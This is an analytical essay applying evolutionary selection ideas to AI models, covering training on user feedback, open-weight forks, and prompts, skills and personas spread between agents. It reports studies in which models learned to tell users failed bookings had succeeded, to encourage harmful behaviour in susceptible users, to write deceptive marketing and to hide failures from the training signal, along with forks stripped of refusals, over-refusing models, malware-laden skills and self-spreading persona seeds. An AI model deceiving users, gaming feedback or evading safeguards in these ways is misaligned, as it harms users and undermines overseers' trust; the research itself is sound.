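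Companies rarely publish how their models change from one round of training to the next, but researchers can study this with simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had one language model, acting as the user, give another model thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then retrained the second model on those ratings over several rounds. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed, but the simulated user couldn't see the error. In another, users asked a therapy chatbot to support something harmful, such as a return to drug use.

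Within a few rounds, the model was telling users that failed bookings had succeeded and endorsing behaviour that users wanted it to endorse. When the researchers made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible to such encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from details of their background. It encouraged their behaviour and gave everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this model and the original.

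Such a model might win an A/B test. If its treatment of the susceptible 2% raised their approval from 50% to 100%, while everyone else's stayed the same, average approval would rise by one percentage point. A large company could easily detect that gain.

The researchers also tried to prevent the harm. Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Using a second model to screen out harmful conversations helped in some tasks. In the booking task, this screening stopped the trained model from falsely claiming success, but the model began to talk users out of travelling instead. The screening had blocked one way of earning approval and left another open, as the PNAS paper would predict for an imperfect filter.

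These users were simulated, and the researchers set some of them up to reward harmful answers. The study therefore shows that training will produce harmful answers when some users reward them, but not how common such users are in real life. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that even a small minority would be enough, because 2% was enough in the simulation.

In another experiment, models competed for an audience's preference instead of an individual user's approval. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people with different personalities chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the version that most of them preferred. A second method also trained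 it to predict what the audience had thought of each version. The researchers then tested the trained models against the originals on 1,024 new items in each field and used GPT-4o to check the texts for false claims and other harms.

The trained models usually won more than half of the contests. Harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The paper's summary reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. With the first method, Llama won 56.3% of contests against the original model, and deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. With the second, it won 55.9%, and deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%.

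The share of Llama's pitches that were misleading rose from 2.28% to 2.60% under the second method. If the researchers checked one pitch for each of the 1,024 products, that is about three more misleading pitches, too few to rule out chance. The rise in Qwen's false social media posts, from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49, is harder to attribute to chance. Llama's false posts fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Competition for an audience can thus favour falsehood, but not in every model.

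Qwen's sales pitches suggest that some of the rise had little to do with winning. Under the first method, the share of its pitches that were misleading rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, while its win rate stayed close to 50%. That increase could be noise or a side effect of the training. Real people responded to Llama's training as the simulated audience had. In 520 of 925 comparisons, they said the trained model's product description would make them more likely to buy.

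El and Zou put each model through only one round of this training, so nobody knows whether the effect would keep growing at the same rate over more rounds or soon level off.

### Staying in use and selling more

A behaviour can earn money for a company without helping the model that produces it stay in use. One of El and Zou's trained models described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Such a claim may sell the case, but the seller, not the buyer, chooses which model to use. The claim helps the model stay in use only if the seller compares models by their sales and if returns, complaints or fines don't cancel the gain. The same applies to a campaign team that picks a model by the votes its statements attract.

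The connection is more direct when the user also decides whether to keep the product. Chai's best scoring model retained 30% more users after a month, so a company that chose by retention would keep it. A chatbot that hints at unfinished business has an advantage if the company selects for session length, and perhaps no disadvantage if it selects for retention. A chatbot that refuses to let people go would do well on session length but badly on retention. HH did well on daily return during its test, but was then withdrawn because of a public reaction that the test had not measured.

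All of this is still breeder selection, but the company often doesn't know which trait produced the better score. Its control over the outcome then depends on whether it has checks that don't rely on user approval, and whether it acts on them when their results conflict with the metric.

None of these experiments followed competing variants until operators replaced them. They measured approval, sales, conversation length or a stated intention to leave, which are at best proxies for how long a variant stays in use. None found a variant whose behaviour made people copy it.

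### Readings for live tests and training on feedback

| Reading | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | On the measured score, about 1.2 standard deviations for the best of five candidates and 2.0 for the best of 27, including luck. Chai's best scoring model kept 1.3 times as many users after thirty days. OpenAI has not published HH's lead. | Estimated for picking a winner; measured at Chai; unknown for HH |
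| Speed | 1.5 to 2 hours per round for Cursor's Tab model and about five hours for Composer; about ten weeks between OpenAI's major updates to GPT-4o | Measured, by the companies themselves |
| Heritability | Probably close to 1 between successive live checkpoints, if each starts from the weights of the one before. No figure for A/B winners, whose successors may start again from the base model. | Estimated within a live loop; unknown between versions |
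| Traits favoured | Flattery in HH, a self-preserving variant until its release; fewer and better suggestions in Tab; habits that hid failures from the training signal in Composer. Misleading claims in some simulated markets, with no demonstrated effect on how long a model stays in use. No known self-spreading variant. | Measured for Tab and in simulations; reported by employees or developers for HH and Composer |

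## Fine-tuned forks of open-weight models

A company that keeps a model's weights private can undo a bad update within days, as OpenAI did with HH. A developer that publishes its weights gives up this control, because anyone can download them, change them and publish the result as a new model, which others can change again. Hugging Face hosts the largest collection of such models. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,669,509 public models there on 28 February 2026. People had uploaded about 734,000 of them in the previous six months, or roughly 4,000 a day.

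### How people make a fork

There are four common methods, and they copy different amounts of the original.

| Method | What the fork copies exactly | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | The architecture and usually the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads | Potentially every weight, mostly by small amounts |
| Adapter | All the original weights | A small set of extra weights, usually trained with LoRA, modifies what the model does |
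| Quantization | The architecture and tokenizer | Every weight is rounded to fewer digits, with little or no further training |
| Merging | Usually the architecture | Each weight combines the weights of two or more models |

Quantization lets a model run in less memory. Seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each but 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

*Inherited Weights* (2026) lists what a fork inherits from its base model, regardless of what the fork is called. Its cultural assumptions and most of its knowledge come from the base's original training. It keeps the base's tokenizer, because replacing that would mean retraining the layer that reads the input. It may also contain things its maker can't see, such as memorised private text or a trigger that somebody planted in the training data. The base's licence also still applies to the fork.

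Fine-tuning can also change traits that nobody meant to change. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers fine-tuned models on data with no intended preference for any animal, the probability that a model would name a particular animal still rose, fell or briefly spiked. Forks therefore differ partly by design and partly through something close to random mutation.

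### Family trees from metadata

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face for *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. Many records name the model's parent, so the researchers could link them into family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has a tree of 147 models over five generations. The base model has eighteen children, only two of which have children of their own.

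Most fine-tuning lineages are similarly short. Of the 191,072 models the study counts as fine-tuned from a recorded parent, only 21% also have a recorded grandparent in the fine-tuning tree, and 6% a great-grandparent. A few lineages reach nearly 40 generations if forks of every kind are included. But people usually start from a well-known base model rather than the best existing fork, which limits how much the effects of selection can accumulate.

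To measure family resemblance, Laufer and colleagues compared the models' metadata, which includes the licence, task, languages and software library. They turned each record into a list of numbers, one per term, giving more weight to terms that are rare across the site. The similarity of two models is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the terms occur in the same proportions and 0 when the lists share no terms. They also tried two other measures and applied all three to the models' documentation. The results showed the same main pattern, in which members of a family resemble each other more than random pairs do and resemblance declines with distance in the tree.

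Models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more than they resemble the parent, which random mutation would not produce. Suppose a parent has ten tags and each child changes two at random. Each child shares eight tags with the parent, but two siblings share only about 6.4 on average, because they usually change different ones. If both children instead make the same two changes, they still share eight tags with the parent but all ten with each other. Laufer and colleagues conclude that changes between parent and child are frequent and mostly go in the same direction.

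Some of this similarity may come from how people upload models. People who make sibling models often use the same software, which fills in part of the record for them. Siblings also carry a tag that names their common parent. The parent lacks this tag, so including it would make siblings look more alike.

The direction of change is clearest for licences. The researchers examined 320,065 links between parent and child models and found that the child's licence differed from the parent's in 15% of them. They could order the twenty most common licences so that 84% of the changes went from an earlier licence to a later one. Licences that restrict use, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, are mostly near the beginning, and permissive ones such as Apache 2.0 come later. Some of these changes may break the terms of the parent's licence. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers'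 preference for openness is stronger than their fear of legal action, although some uploaders may have picked a familiar licence without checking.

Languages and documentation also change in consistent directions. Base models often list many languages, while their fine-tuned descendants tend to list only a few, most often English. A fine-tuned model's card (the page describing the model) is on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivative models have cards labeled as automatically generated.

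These are differences between parents and children, so they belong to the transmission term of the Price equation. They don't show that forks with permissive licences or short cards leave more descendants. Selection may even favour longer cards, since Wu, Yang and colleagues found that popular models have them. Cards could then get shorter with each generation even though people prefer models with long ones. The link between popularity and card length could also arise because makers write longer cards once a model has become popular.

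The study measured what people wrote about the models, not how the models behave. The description of a fork of a multilingual model may list only English, but the fork may still answer well in French because it has most of its parent's weights.

### Can relatives be recognised by their answers?

In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared the answers that 305 language models gave to the same 600 prompts. They used another model to convert each answer into numbers that represent its meaning. For each of the 305 models, they joined the numbers for all its answers and compressed them into a short list, the model's "DNA". Models that give similar answers have similar lists.

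The researchers then trained a classifier to distinguish 83 pairs of models with a documented relationship from 83 random pairs. In the best version, a related pair scored higher than an unrelated one about 99% of the time. Guessing by whether two models came from the same organisation reached only 61%. Family resemblance is therefore easy to detect in behaviour, at least against random pairs. This does not measure heritability, because a child could lose most of what distinguished its parent from other models in the family, and the two would still be easy to tell from a random pair.

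Fine-tuning one Llama model on ten mathematics examples moved its DNA by 0.69 units, and using ten thousand examples moved it by 0.80. Perhaps the first few examples changed the style of nearly every answer, and the rest added little that this measure could detect. If so, the amount of fine-tuning data is a poor guide to how much a fork will differ from its parent.

It is harder to work out which relative is the parent. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, built 25 small family trees, so they knew every model's true parent. Fine-tuning makes a model assign a higher probability to the examples it was trained on, and its children partly inherit this. The researchers' main method compared these probabilities across models and identified the correct parent 74% of the time, or 56% with new examples of the same tasks. Random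 guessing would be right about 17% of the time in most of the trees.

The same experiment also looked for traces of tasks on which a model's ancestors, but not the model itself, had been fine-tuned. The original training examples became more probable, as expected, in 22 of 24 cases, but new examples of the same tasks did so in only 11 of 24, no better than chance. For a model's own most recent task, new examples became more probable in 25 of 32 cases. Descendants seem to retain particular texts better than a general improvement at the task, and further fine-tuning on something else can erase that improvement.

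Some inherited traces survive fine-tuning but have no obvious use. According to *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), the random numbers a model's training starts from leave a detectable mark on its forks. Vicuna, a fork of Llama 2, still carried that mark after fine-tuning on 370 million tokens.

### Which dispositions survive fine-tuning?

Refusal of harmful requests is one of the few dispositions that researchers have tracked from parent models to their forks. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) measured it by recording a model's internal activity on harmful prompts, subtracting its average activity on harmless ones, and treating the difference as a direction. They then compared the directions of base models and their forks, including the most-liked forks of each type on Hugging Face, using cosine similarity, where 1 means that the direction is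 unchanged.

| Type of fork | Cosine with the parent's refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Quantized | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Adapter | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.68 to 0.93 |
| Merged | 0.67 to 0.79 |

Independently trained models had cosines close to 0. The average direction across unrelated models is therefore close to zero, and a fork's cosine is roughly the share of its parent's distinctive direction that it keeps. The cosines can serve as rough estimates of heritability, but only for the internal direction. Two forks that people had altered to stop refusing requests still had cosines of about 0.5 with their parents, so a model can lose the behaviour and still keep much of the direction.

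Fine-tuning on harmful examples can remove most of a model's refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that one model refused fewer than 30% of the prompts in each of three safety tests after LoRA fine-tuning on such examples. But fewer refusals do not always mean more harmful answers, since a model can answer a dangerous question safely. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a small Llama model whose harmful answers became rarer during fine-tuning while its compliance rose overall. Whether a fork counts as having inherited safety therefore depends on whether researchers measure refusals or harmful answers.

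A developer's own releases are more consistent than forks of its models. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026), an audit of 21 open models, found that Llama models tended to refuse too many harmless requests, while DeepSeek and Qwen models were more likely to answer harmful ones. These tendencies persisted across generations and sizes, which the paper attributes mainly to the final stages of training. If that is right, the trait persists because the developer reuses its training recipe, which people who fork a model may not use.

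Other dispositions come partly from the base and partly from fine-tuning. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) compares a fine-tuned version of Olmo 3 with its base. The deeper a bias was, by the paper's measure, the more often the base already preferred the same answer, while shallower biases more often came from the fine-tuning data. The tendency to give in to misleading cues seems to come mostly from fine-tuning. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), base models hardly ever did this, but the rate at which models abandoned an answer they knew to follow a cue rose from 5.3% to 57.7% after the first stage of fine-tuning.

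Reward models can inherit preferences from the base models they are built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that reward models built on Llama tend to favour words about agency, such as individual achievement, while those built on Gemma tend to favour words about communion, such as relationships. It traces both tendencies to the base models. A developer who uses such a reward model to train other models may therefore pass on the base model's preferences to models that have none of its weights.

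### Merging as recombination

Merging gives a fork more than one parent. In the simplest version, each weight of the child is a weighted average of the parents' corresponding weights:

θ_child = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

With α = 0.5, both parents contribute equally. The method works best when the parents are forks of the same base, because their corresponding weights still have similar functions.

Laufer and colleagues compare merging to sexual reproduction, but averaging two models' weights blends the parents, while sexual reproduction passes on whole genes. A rare gene's effect can therefore disappear in one generation and return in the next. If a trait follows the average of the weights, and people merge random pairs and keep only the merged models, the trait's variance halves each round. After five rounds, only about 3% of the original variance is left for selection to act on. Some merging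 methods avoid this by taking whole layers from one parent or the other.

In evolutionary model merging, a program searches for the best way to combine the parents. Suppose a developer has one fork that is good at Japanese and another that is good at mathematics. The program creates twenty merges, each from its own recipe (one value of α per layer), and tests them on mathematics problems in Japanese. It keeps the recipes of the best few, alters or combines them, and creates twenty more merges. The recipes vary, the better ones leave more descendants, and the descendants resemble them, so Lewontin's conditions all hold.

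Selection in such a search can be strong and fast. The best of twenty merges scores on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, though part of that lead may be luck, and a round takes only as long as the tests because nothing needs training. But the search can only combine what the original parents contain, so it will eventually run out of useful variation. It also selects only on what the tests measure, so if the mathematics fork rarely refuses a request, the winning merge may inherit that too.

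Merging remains a minor route for heredity. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) covers 2.2 billion Hugging Face downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. In its sample of the most popular models, merged models accounted for 3.8% of downloads in 2023 and 1.3% in 2025.

### The opportunity for selection

A few models have thousands of forks and most have none. Biologists measure this kind of inequality with the opportunity for selection, which is the variance in the number of offspring divided by the square of the mean:

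I = Var(n) / n̄²

If one of 100 models has 90 children, another has 10 and the other 98 have none, the mean number of children is 1. The mean of the squares is (90² + 10²)/100 = 82, so the variance is 82 − 1 = 81, and I = 81/1² = 81.

This number sets a limit on the strength of selection. The selection term of the Price equation is the covariance of a trait with relative fitness, and the standard deviation of relative fitness is √I. If the correlation between the trait and the number of offspring is r, the strength of selection is

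S/σ_z = r√I

In the example √I is 9, so even a correlation of 0.1 would give a strength of 0.9 standard deviations.

However, a large I doesn't mean that people selected any trait. Suppose developers chose the model with 90 children because it came from a famous company. Nine-tenths of the next generation would then start from its weights and inherit its politeness, its cultural assumptions and its faults. Even a trait unrelated to fame would typically shift by √(I/N) = √(81/100) = 0.9 standard deviations, up or down by chance. That is slightly more than the shift produced by discarding the lower half of a population. By Godfrey-Smith's causal clause, this shift isn't natural selection on the trait, because the trait didn't help the model get its children.

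Laufer and colleagues published counts that allow the same calculation for Hugging Face. The 1,862,846 models had an average of 0.10 fine-tuned children each, with a variance of about 129, which gives an I of about 12,200. Models uploaded shortly before the count had no time to leave offspring, which raises this figure. Offspring are so unevenly distributed that two fine-tuned models picked at random have the same parent about once in 152 tries, as if 152 equally popular parents had produced them all. With that many parents, chance would typically shift a trait unrelated to popularity by about 0.08 standard deviations. The real shift could be larger because many of the popular parents come from the same few developers and resemble each other.

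A model's popularity on the site is closely related to how it is presented. Wu, Yang and colleagues trained a program to predict downloads from 31 features, such as the length of the model card, the number of files and the size of the model. None of the 31 recorded how the model responds to a prompt. Given one popular and one unpopular model, the program still ranked the popular one higher 86% of the time. Laufer and colleagues found that models with a DOI, a permanent identifier like those given to journal articles, had 29 times as many downloads as those without. A DOI doesn't change a model's behaviour, but it may make the model look more trustworthy, and makers of popular models may be more likely to request one.

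Popular models can also become more popular because visitors can sort models by downloads and see the most downloaded ones first. Most models get very little attention. Among those at least six months old and larger than 300 megabytes, 93% had at most one like.

### What makers and downloaders choose

Downloads are an imperfect record of people's choices. Longpre and colleagues note that some software downloads an old model each time it runs its tests, even though nobody wants to use that model. They therefore counted at most one download per user per day, and some of their analyses included only downloads within a year of a model's release.

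The clearest preference in the download data is for models that are cheap and easy to run. Quantized models rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. Three organisations that mainly repackage other people's models received over 22% of downloads of models from the most recent year. Quantization copies a model with very little change, so the base models that repackagers choose become more common without getting any better.

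People presumably also want models that are good at a particular task, since that is the usual reason to fine-tune one. How much this affects a model's popularity is hard to judge, because Wu, Yang and colleagues recorded whether a model's metadata included test results, but not how good the results were. The licence changes suggest a preference for permissive terms, at least among makers, but they don't show whether such terms attract more downloads.

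Some developers modify open-weight models to remove their refusals. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original models of this kind on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 repackaged copies. An automated tool that appeared in late 2025 made them easier to produce, and the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to 338. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) used a different method and found 11,598 such models among more than 700,000. They averaged 15,461 downloads.

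These figures support the PNAS paper's warning that downstream users can reverse a developer's selection for docility, but they don't show how strong the reversal is. The 10a Labs total, including merges and datasets, is about 0.5% of everything on Hugging Face. The average of 2.4 copies per original is informative only when compared with the average for ordinary forks of similar quality and size.

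The maker's identity also seems to matter. One account's 192 originals averaged 9.4 repackaged copies each (about 1,800 in total), while the other originals averaged about 1.9. That account may have better models or just a better reputation. Similarly, one model family, Dolphin, powers 30% of the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found. The company attributes this mainly to Dolphin's presence in the registry of Ollama, a program for running models locally, because developers can install it from there with one command.

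### Copies that outlast withdrawal

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, users there lost access to it. A developer that withdraws an open-weight model can delete its own page for the model, but anyone who still has the weights can run them, fine-tune them or upload them again under another name.

Repackaging makes a model harder to remove, even if nobody intends it to. Suppose each public copy has a 50% chance of disappearing within a year, independently of the others. A model with four copies then has a 94% chance of remaining available after a year, compared with 50% for a model with one copy. In practice, removals are not independent. Three accounts produced 52% of the repackaged copies in the 10a Labs data, so a platform could remove many at once. One of those accounts, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. Files that users had already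 downloaded from the account were unaffected.

Old models can also keep spreading through new copies. Longpre and colleagues list two repositories of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model from 2022, among the most downloaded repositories created between August 2024 and August 2025. Together they received 3.5% of downloads in that group.

Storage is cheap, so a fork that nobody uses can survive for years. Selection among open models therefore depends more on which ones people keep running and copying than on which files survive.

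No one knows whether forks gain from self-preserving behaviour. To find out, researchers would have to measure a tendency such as resisting interruption in many forks of the same model, then compare how many users and descendants each fork had a year later, adjusting for how well known its publisher is. None of the studies of downloads, family trees or behaviour measured both such a tendency and the forks' later success.

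A fork's behaviour probably has only a weak effect on how widely it spreads. People usually see a fork's name, rank and model card before they try it, so its behaviour matters only after that. A fork that resisted modification would also be a poor starting point for further forks and would probably leave fewer descendants. Willingness to answer any request is more likely to be an advantage, because people look for it and recommend models that have it. Even then, much of the advantage may come from the label. One of the largest repackagers chose models by searching their names and descriptions for words associated with missing safeguards, so a fork could have been copied for its description whether or not the description was accurate.

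### Readings for forks

| Reading | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | The opportunity for selection is about 12,200 for fine-tuned offspring on Hugging Face. How much of it acts on any behaviour is not known, since fame and presentation also affect who gets copied. | Estimated for the opportunity; unknown for behaviour |
| Speed | About 4,000 new public models a day, not all of them forks. The deepest lineages reached nearly 40 generations in at most six years, or under two months per generation, but only 21% of fine-tuned models have a recorded grandparent. | Measured for supply; estimated for generation time |
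| Heritability | For the internal direction linked to refusal, about 0.97 to 0.99 in quantized forks, 0.80 to 0.96 with adapters, 0.68 to 0.93 after fine-tuning and 0.67 to 0.79 after merging. No comparable figures for refusal itself or most other behaviour. | Estimated for the direction; unknown for most behaviour |
| Traits favoured | Low running cost, and in one part of the market few refusals, which may make a fork self-spreading. The effect of self-preserving behaviour has not been established. | Measured for the rise of quantized models; unknown for the rest |

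## Prompts, skills and personas passed between agents and users

Copying a prompt takes seconds, whereas making a fork usually takes a large download and some training. A prompt can change what a model does without altering its weights. Text becomes heritable material when it changes the behavior of an agent that reads it and the agent or its user then passes it on, word for word or as a paraphrase. The model supplies the machinery that gives the text an effect, as a cell does for a virus that infects it.

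Text spreads in three main ways. People copy prompts and instruction files by hand. Agents, or the developers who run them, install shared instructions from online registries. Agents also post text where other agents read it, and this can happen without a person in between.

### The spreading threshold

A text keeps spreading only if each copy leads, on average, to more than one further copy that still works. Epidemiologists apply the same rule to infections. If each copy leads to b new copies per round, and a share f of them still work, the number of working copies changes each round by a factor of

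R = b × f

With 1.5 new copies and 60% fidelity, R is 0.9. About 35% of the original number is left after ten rounds, and the text eventually dies out. With 80% fidelity, R is 1.2 and the number grows about sixfold in ten rounds (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). People copy both texts equally often, so the difference comes entirely from fidelity. Even an exact copy can fail when it is used with a different model.

Even above the threshold, most new texts die out. If each copy gives rise to a random number of working copies, Poisson-distributed with a mean of 1.2, a text that starts as a single copy dies out about 69% of the time. A text that caught on may therefore be no better than many that died out.

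### What survives repeated paraphrase

Agents often pass on the gist of a text instead of its exact words. Psychologists have long studied how people do this, using transmission chains in which each person retells what the previous one said, as in the game of telephone. Researchers now run the same experiment with language models, giving each new instance only the previous instance's text.

Some parts of a text last much longer than others. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, a preliminary 2024 study, passed a story through 50 agents. The word "magic" survived almost to the end, while "learn" disappeared within the first few retellings.

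The changes may also have a direction. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) borrows the idea of an attractor from research on human culture. An attractor is a stable form towards which many different texts drift as people or models retell them. Attractors matter for selection because they destroy heredity. If each retelling keeps 80% of a text's difference from the attractor, about 3.5% (0.8¹⁵) of the difference is left after fifteen retellings. All the texts then look alike because of the model, so almost nothing about their ancestors can be inferred from the resemblance.

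The experimenter's instructions may also affect how much of a message a chain preserves. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated an earlier telephone experiment with 20 texts, 15 retellings and three sets of instructions. One set removed every directive about accuracy, to show how the model changes a message when it isn't asked to be faithful. Agents outside the laboratory seldom receive such directives, so experiments that include them may overstate how faithfully those agents pass messages on.

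### Prompts that start a persona

Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) is the fullest account of people spreading prompts by hand. Lopez read hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts and found many users who believed they had "awakened" a persona in a chatbot, a character with a name and a continuing identity. Many of these characters wrote at length about spirals, recursion and their own awareness, so she calls them Spiral Personas. She found almost no cases from before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April. The vast majority of cases began with GPT-4o.

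These users shared short prompts, called seeds, meant to start a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. According to Lopez, they tested the seeds before posting them. They also made "spores", longer collections of notes that define one persona so that a user can restart it in a new conversation or on another company's model. Most people kept their spores for themselves. GPT-4o's retirement gave them a reason to move their personas elsewhere.

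When Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT with GPT-5, about half the attempts produced a persona of the expected type. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that about 30% of personas went on to launch a project with their user, such as spreading seeds. If both figures held generally, roughly 15% of the people who tried a seed would end up with a project (0.5 × 0.3). For seeds to keep spreading, each project would then have to lead about seven new people to try one, and more if some projects spread no seeds. Nobody has counted how many people try a seed because of a project.

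Neither figure is a reliable rate, because Lopez looked for accounts that matched a pattern she had already noticed, and she looked mainly on one public site. Someone who tried a seed once and lost interest, or who never posted about a persona, would leave little trace there. The sample therefore favours the texts that spread most and the users who spread them.

How much a seed passes on is also uncertain. One commenter on the post compares seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold while carrying very little information. If GPT-4o already had a tendency to produce such characters, a seed might merely trigger it. Different seeds would then start much the same persona, and the heritability of the persona's traits would be close to zero however widely the seeds spread. Consistent with this, Lopez reports that some users were upset to find their supposedly private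 insights in other people's posts and suspected theft. She takes this as a sign that the themes arose independently. The Spiral Persona may therefore be an attractor, in the sense used in the telephone experiments.

Spores probably carry more information. In another comment, a user describes condensing long conversations into a short "personality sigil", which produced the same persona on models from four other companies. Models that reason at length before answering tended to drop the character. The evidence is one person's recollection of a period when, by their own account, they had grandiose delusions. A better test would give several spores to the same model and ask independent judges to match each resulting persona to its spore.

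Other commenters dispute the word "parasitic". One argues that people who believe they are helping a sentient being are acting from misguided altruism, and that predicting which texts will spread requires understanding such motives. Another replies that the texts that spread best will claim sentience whether or not the claim is true. Both can be right, because people who believe the claim are just as likely to copy the text if the claim is false. Lopez answers that a host's consent does not settle whether something is a parasite.

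*Persona Parasitology*, a later post, examines what the comparison with parasites predicts. If copying drives the spread, the wording of seeds should form family trees, with each version closer to its source than to other versions. If GPT-4o produced the personas unprompted, new cases should drop when the model is removed. Lopez did see a marked decline in August 2025, when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. However, seeds that worked best on GPT-4o would also have lost much of their effect then, so the timing does not distinguish between the two explanations. Comparing the wording of seeds could, but Lopez did not attempt it.

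### Skills from shared registries

People also share instructions for ordinary work. A skill is a package that gives an agent a new ability, such as editing spreadsheets or reviewing code. It is usually one text file with a name, a description, instructions in plain language and often some code. Public registries of skills appeared in late 2025. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) found 1,640,440 skills listed on one of them, SkillsMP, on 6 June 2026.

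Registries don't record which skill came from which, so Zhu, Guo and colleagues built a program that looks for copies by comparing the description, instructions and code of each pair of skills (*Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, 2026). They ran it on 137,470 skills from SkillsMP.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact duplicates | 14.6% of skills |
| Skills that closely resemble at least one other | 66.8% |
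| Resembling pairs with different authors | 95.3% |
| Modified pairs within families of skills that share a name | 97% |

If most of these pairs come from copying, skills easily meet Lewontin's conditions of heredity and variation, because people copy one another's skills on a large scale and the copies nearly always differ. Accounts that republish other people's work explain only part of the pattern, since 56.1% of skills still resemble another one when the ten largest accounts are excluded.

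But Zhu and colleagues stress that the program detects similarity, not descent. Two people may independently write similar instructions for the same software. False matches could also be a bigger problem than the program's test results suggest. In the main test, half of the 300 pairs were true copies, and about 98% of the pairs the program flagged at the strict setting were correct. On the registry, it scored about 5 billion pairs, nearly all presumably unrelated. If it wrongly linked one unrelated pair in 10,000, it would create about 500,000 false links, nearly half of the 1.06 million it reported. A test with 150 unrelated pairs is too small to detect such a low error rate. One of the resulting groups contains 61,651 skills, far too many to be a single family.

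Even the share of exact duplicates is uncertain. *Skills Are Not Islands* found that only 0.52% of 1.43 million files from the same registry were identical to another. The smaller study's figure was about 28 times as high. The two studies took different samples at different times, but it is unclear whether that explains so large a gap.

The third condition, that some skills leave more copies because of their traits, lacks direct evidence. Zhu and colleagues found that 67% of the skills in families of at least three had a relative that was at least as good on length, number of code blocks and amount of explanation, and better on at least one. This doesn't show that better versions are replacing worse ones, since the worse ones are still listed. A high figure is also likely wherever versions vary, even without selection. The families average about 6.5 members, so if the three measures always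 agreed, about 85% of skills would have a better relative, because only one member of each family would not. To detect selection, researchers would need to know how often agents install each version.

A registry's design affects which traits would help a skill spread. The 2026 survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* distinguishes registries that agents search from systems that send new skills out to them. Where agents search, a skill's description matters a great deal, because an agent has to find the skill before it can use the instructions. A skill with an appealing description could therefore spread further than a better skill with a dull one, and the survey lists manipulation of search among the problems registries face. Marketplaces also use reviews and moderation, which are forms of breeder selection.

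Harmful additions to a skill are not always copied along with the rest of it. Zhu and colleagues identified 22 skills from a campaign in January 2026 that hid password-stealing software in otherwise useful packages. Many other skills closely resembled the useful part, but only three of these matches included the malware. Most likely, the attackers copied legitimate skills and added the malware, and few people copied the altered versions. Skills can therefore be very similar overall even when they rarely share a particular trait.

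### Moltbook

On a forum for AI agents, text might spread without anyone choosing to copy it. Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a site where agents post, comment and vote. Many run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes them every four hours or more to read the site and decide whether to post. By 2 February, Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). Agents soon posted manifestos against humanity and texts of a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism.

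The evidence does not support a clean separation between agents and humans on Moltbook, although *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes it as a society of over two million agents with no human users in the loop. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, recounts that the security company Wiz found an exposed database showing about 17,000 human accounts behind 1.5 million agents. Reporters at 404 Media found that people could post directly as any agent.

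Li tried to separate agents that ran by themselves from those that people prompted. An agent that wakes on a timer should post at more regular intervals than one that a person prompts, so Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's posting intervals by their mean. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% had a ratio below 0.5, which Li counts as autonomous. Another 54.8% were above 1.0, which suggests human influence, and the rest were ambiguous. None of the six viral themes Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

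Timing is an imperfect guide to whether an agent acted alone, because a person can schedule prompts at regular intervals and a badly maintained server can make an autonomous agent post irregularly. Li's timing measure also had no significant association with promotional language or with the characteristics of the owners' accounts. *Let There Be Claws* concludes that public records alone cannot settle how much people contributed. Still, the results are enough to show that the viral texts did not necessarily come from agents acting alone.

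Even if humans wrote the first copies, selection could still occur if agents then repeated some texts more than others. Li cites a study by Lin and colleagues in which about a third of messages duplicated viral templates. Some of this duplication may be ordinary spam, since Li found that four accounts produced 32% of all comments in a two-week sample.

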